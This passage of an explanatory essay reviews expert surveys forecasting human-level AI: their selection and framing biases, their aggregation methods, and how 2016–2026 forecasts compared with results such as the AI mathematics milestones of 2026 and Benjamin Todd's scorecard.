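A group's average forecast can change over time because different people answer, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows individuals. Several AI Futures researchers moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The HLMI series from 2016 to 2023 is the best of the repeated surveys because its wording stayed the same. The 2023 edition covered four more publication venues than the earlier ones, but respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

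### Selection and framing

People tend not to answer questions they think are silly, and they tend to believe that goals they are working towards are achievable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the second tendency among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. The response rates in Müller and Bostrom's survey fit this pattern, ranging from 65 per cent at the AGI conferences to 10 per cent in the Greek association. However, Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the AGI conferences, whereas the Greek members received the request through a mailing list, so familiarity with the senders could also explain the gap.

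Grace and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by not mentioning the subject of the 2016 survey in the invitation. They then compared 406 respondents with 399 people who had not replied. Respondents had fewer citations on average (2,741 against 4,528) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). Neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's HLMI date, so these differences probably had little effect on the results. The dates varied far more with where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. In 2023, respondents from Asia expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than everyone else.

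Framing is a more serious problem, because similar people can give different answers depending on how a question is framed. The 2023 survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

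Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Respondents answered the occupation question after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made them think of specific obstacles. Some may have considered physical work only when they read about occupations. Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions said to ignore adoption.

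The forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. Half were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and their combined answers reached 50 per cent at 34 years. The published forecast of 2047 gives both versions equal weight, though nobody knows which is more accurate.

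Each respondent gives only three points, so to get one date from the answers, analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then combine hundreds of curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Müller and Bostrom instead took the median of the years that people wrote down. This difference in method is one more reason not to read much into a gap of a few years between their survey and the later ones.

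### How the forecasts have turned out

Very few forecasts of human-level AI are old enough to check. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2022. Its absence that year does not prove them wrong, since an event with a 10 per cent chance usually does not happen. Michie's 1972 survey can be checked, because its respondents' median date was 2022. No machine could do most human work by then, so their typical answer was too early.

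Forecasts of narrower milestones are easier to check, and they were wrong in both directions. In 2016 the median forecast was that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee in under six years, but in 2023 researchers still placed that in the future. Forecasts for mathematics were too pessimistic. In 2016 the median forecast was that AI would take about 43 years to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals. In 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million award. Levent Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in 2026.

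The writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, slightly later than the date given in 2023. According to Todd, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one as early as September 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

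Most of the other forecasts that Todd examined were also too low:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
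| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical panellist underestimated the results by even more. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

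Experts have so far tended to treat faster progress as temporary. Todd thinks many of his own forecasts were too low because, in early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. The panel made a similar error in its time-horizon forecasts a year later, which is harder to justify because the faster trend had by then lasted about two years.

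His other mistake was to treat a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test as equal to one from 10 to 12, although measured in odds the first rise is about as large as one from 10 to 20.

Todd's scorecard is not a fair sample of expert predictions. Most of the worst misses were on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers and developers have trained their systems hardest. The forecasts also all depended on the same trend, so several misses provide little more evidence than one. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was too optimistic.

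Recent forecasting errors are a good reason to expect AI to pass tests sooner than a survey's median date. They are a weaker reason to expect AI to do every job sooner, because jobs depend more on physical work and tasks without clear answers.

### The milestones of 2011

In their poll, Sandberg and Bostrom asked which milestone, once reached, would make respondents expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. They printed 24 answers. Ten involved simulating a brain or matching an animal, such as a mouse, rat, dog, crow, monkey or ape. Others named toddler-level intelligence, winning an Oxford Union-style debate, or an AI writing a world-beating chess program. One person thought the milestone had already passed, and two could not name one.

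One respondent listed "AI mathematicians as good as the best human mathematicians" among several sufficient signs. The results of autumn 2026 come close. If they count, then by the respondent's rule human-level machine intelligence would arrive in about 2031. They may not fully count, because proving a given statement is only part of a mathematician's work, which also includes deciding which questions are worth asking and building theories that others can use.

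The rule also depended on the assumption that a machine could reach the top of mathematics only if it was close to human ability in general. In many of the other answers, respondents assumed that AI would progress from the level of simple animals to that of small children and then adults. Instead, AI reached research mathematics while no robot had the everyday dexterity of a toddler. Success at the hardest intellectual tasks is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than it seemed in 2011.

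Another respondent named "an AI that is a human level AI researcher". This milestone depends less on that assumption, because such a system could work on any abilities still missing. AI has not fully reached it. Models can run experiments efficiently and have probably helped to double the pace at Anthropic, but people have done better at inventing new methods in the tests so far. In 2016 European respondents expected AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job in 80 years, and North Americans in about 124. Both dates are well after the one by which the survey as a whole expected machines to do every task better than people. AI research is one of those tasks, so the forecasts for AI research and for all tasks cannot both be right.
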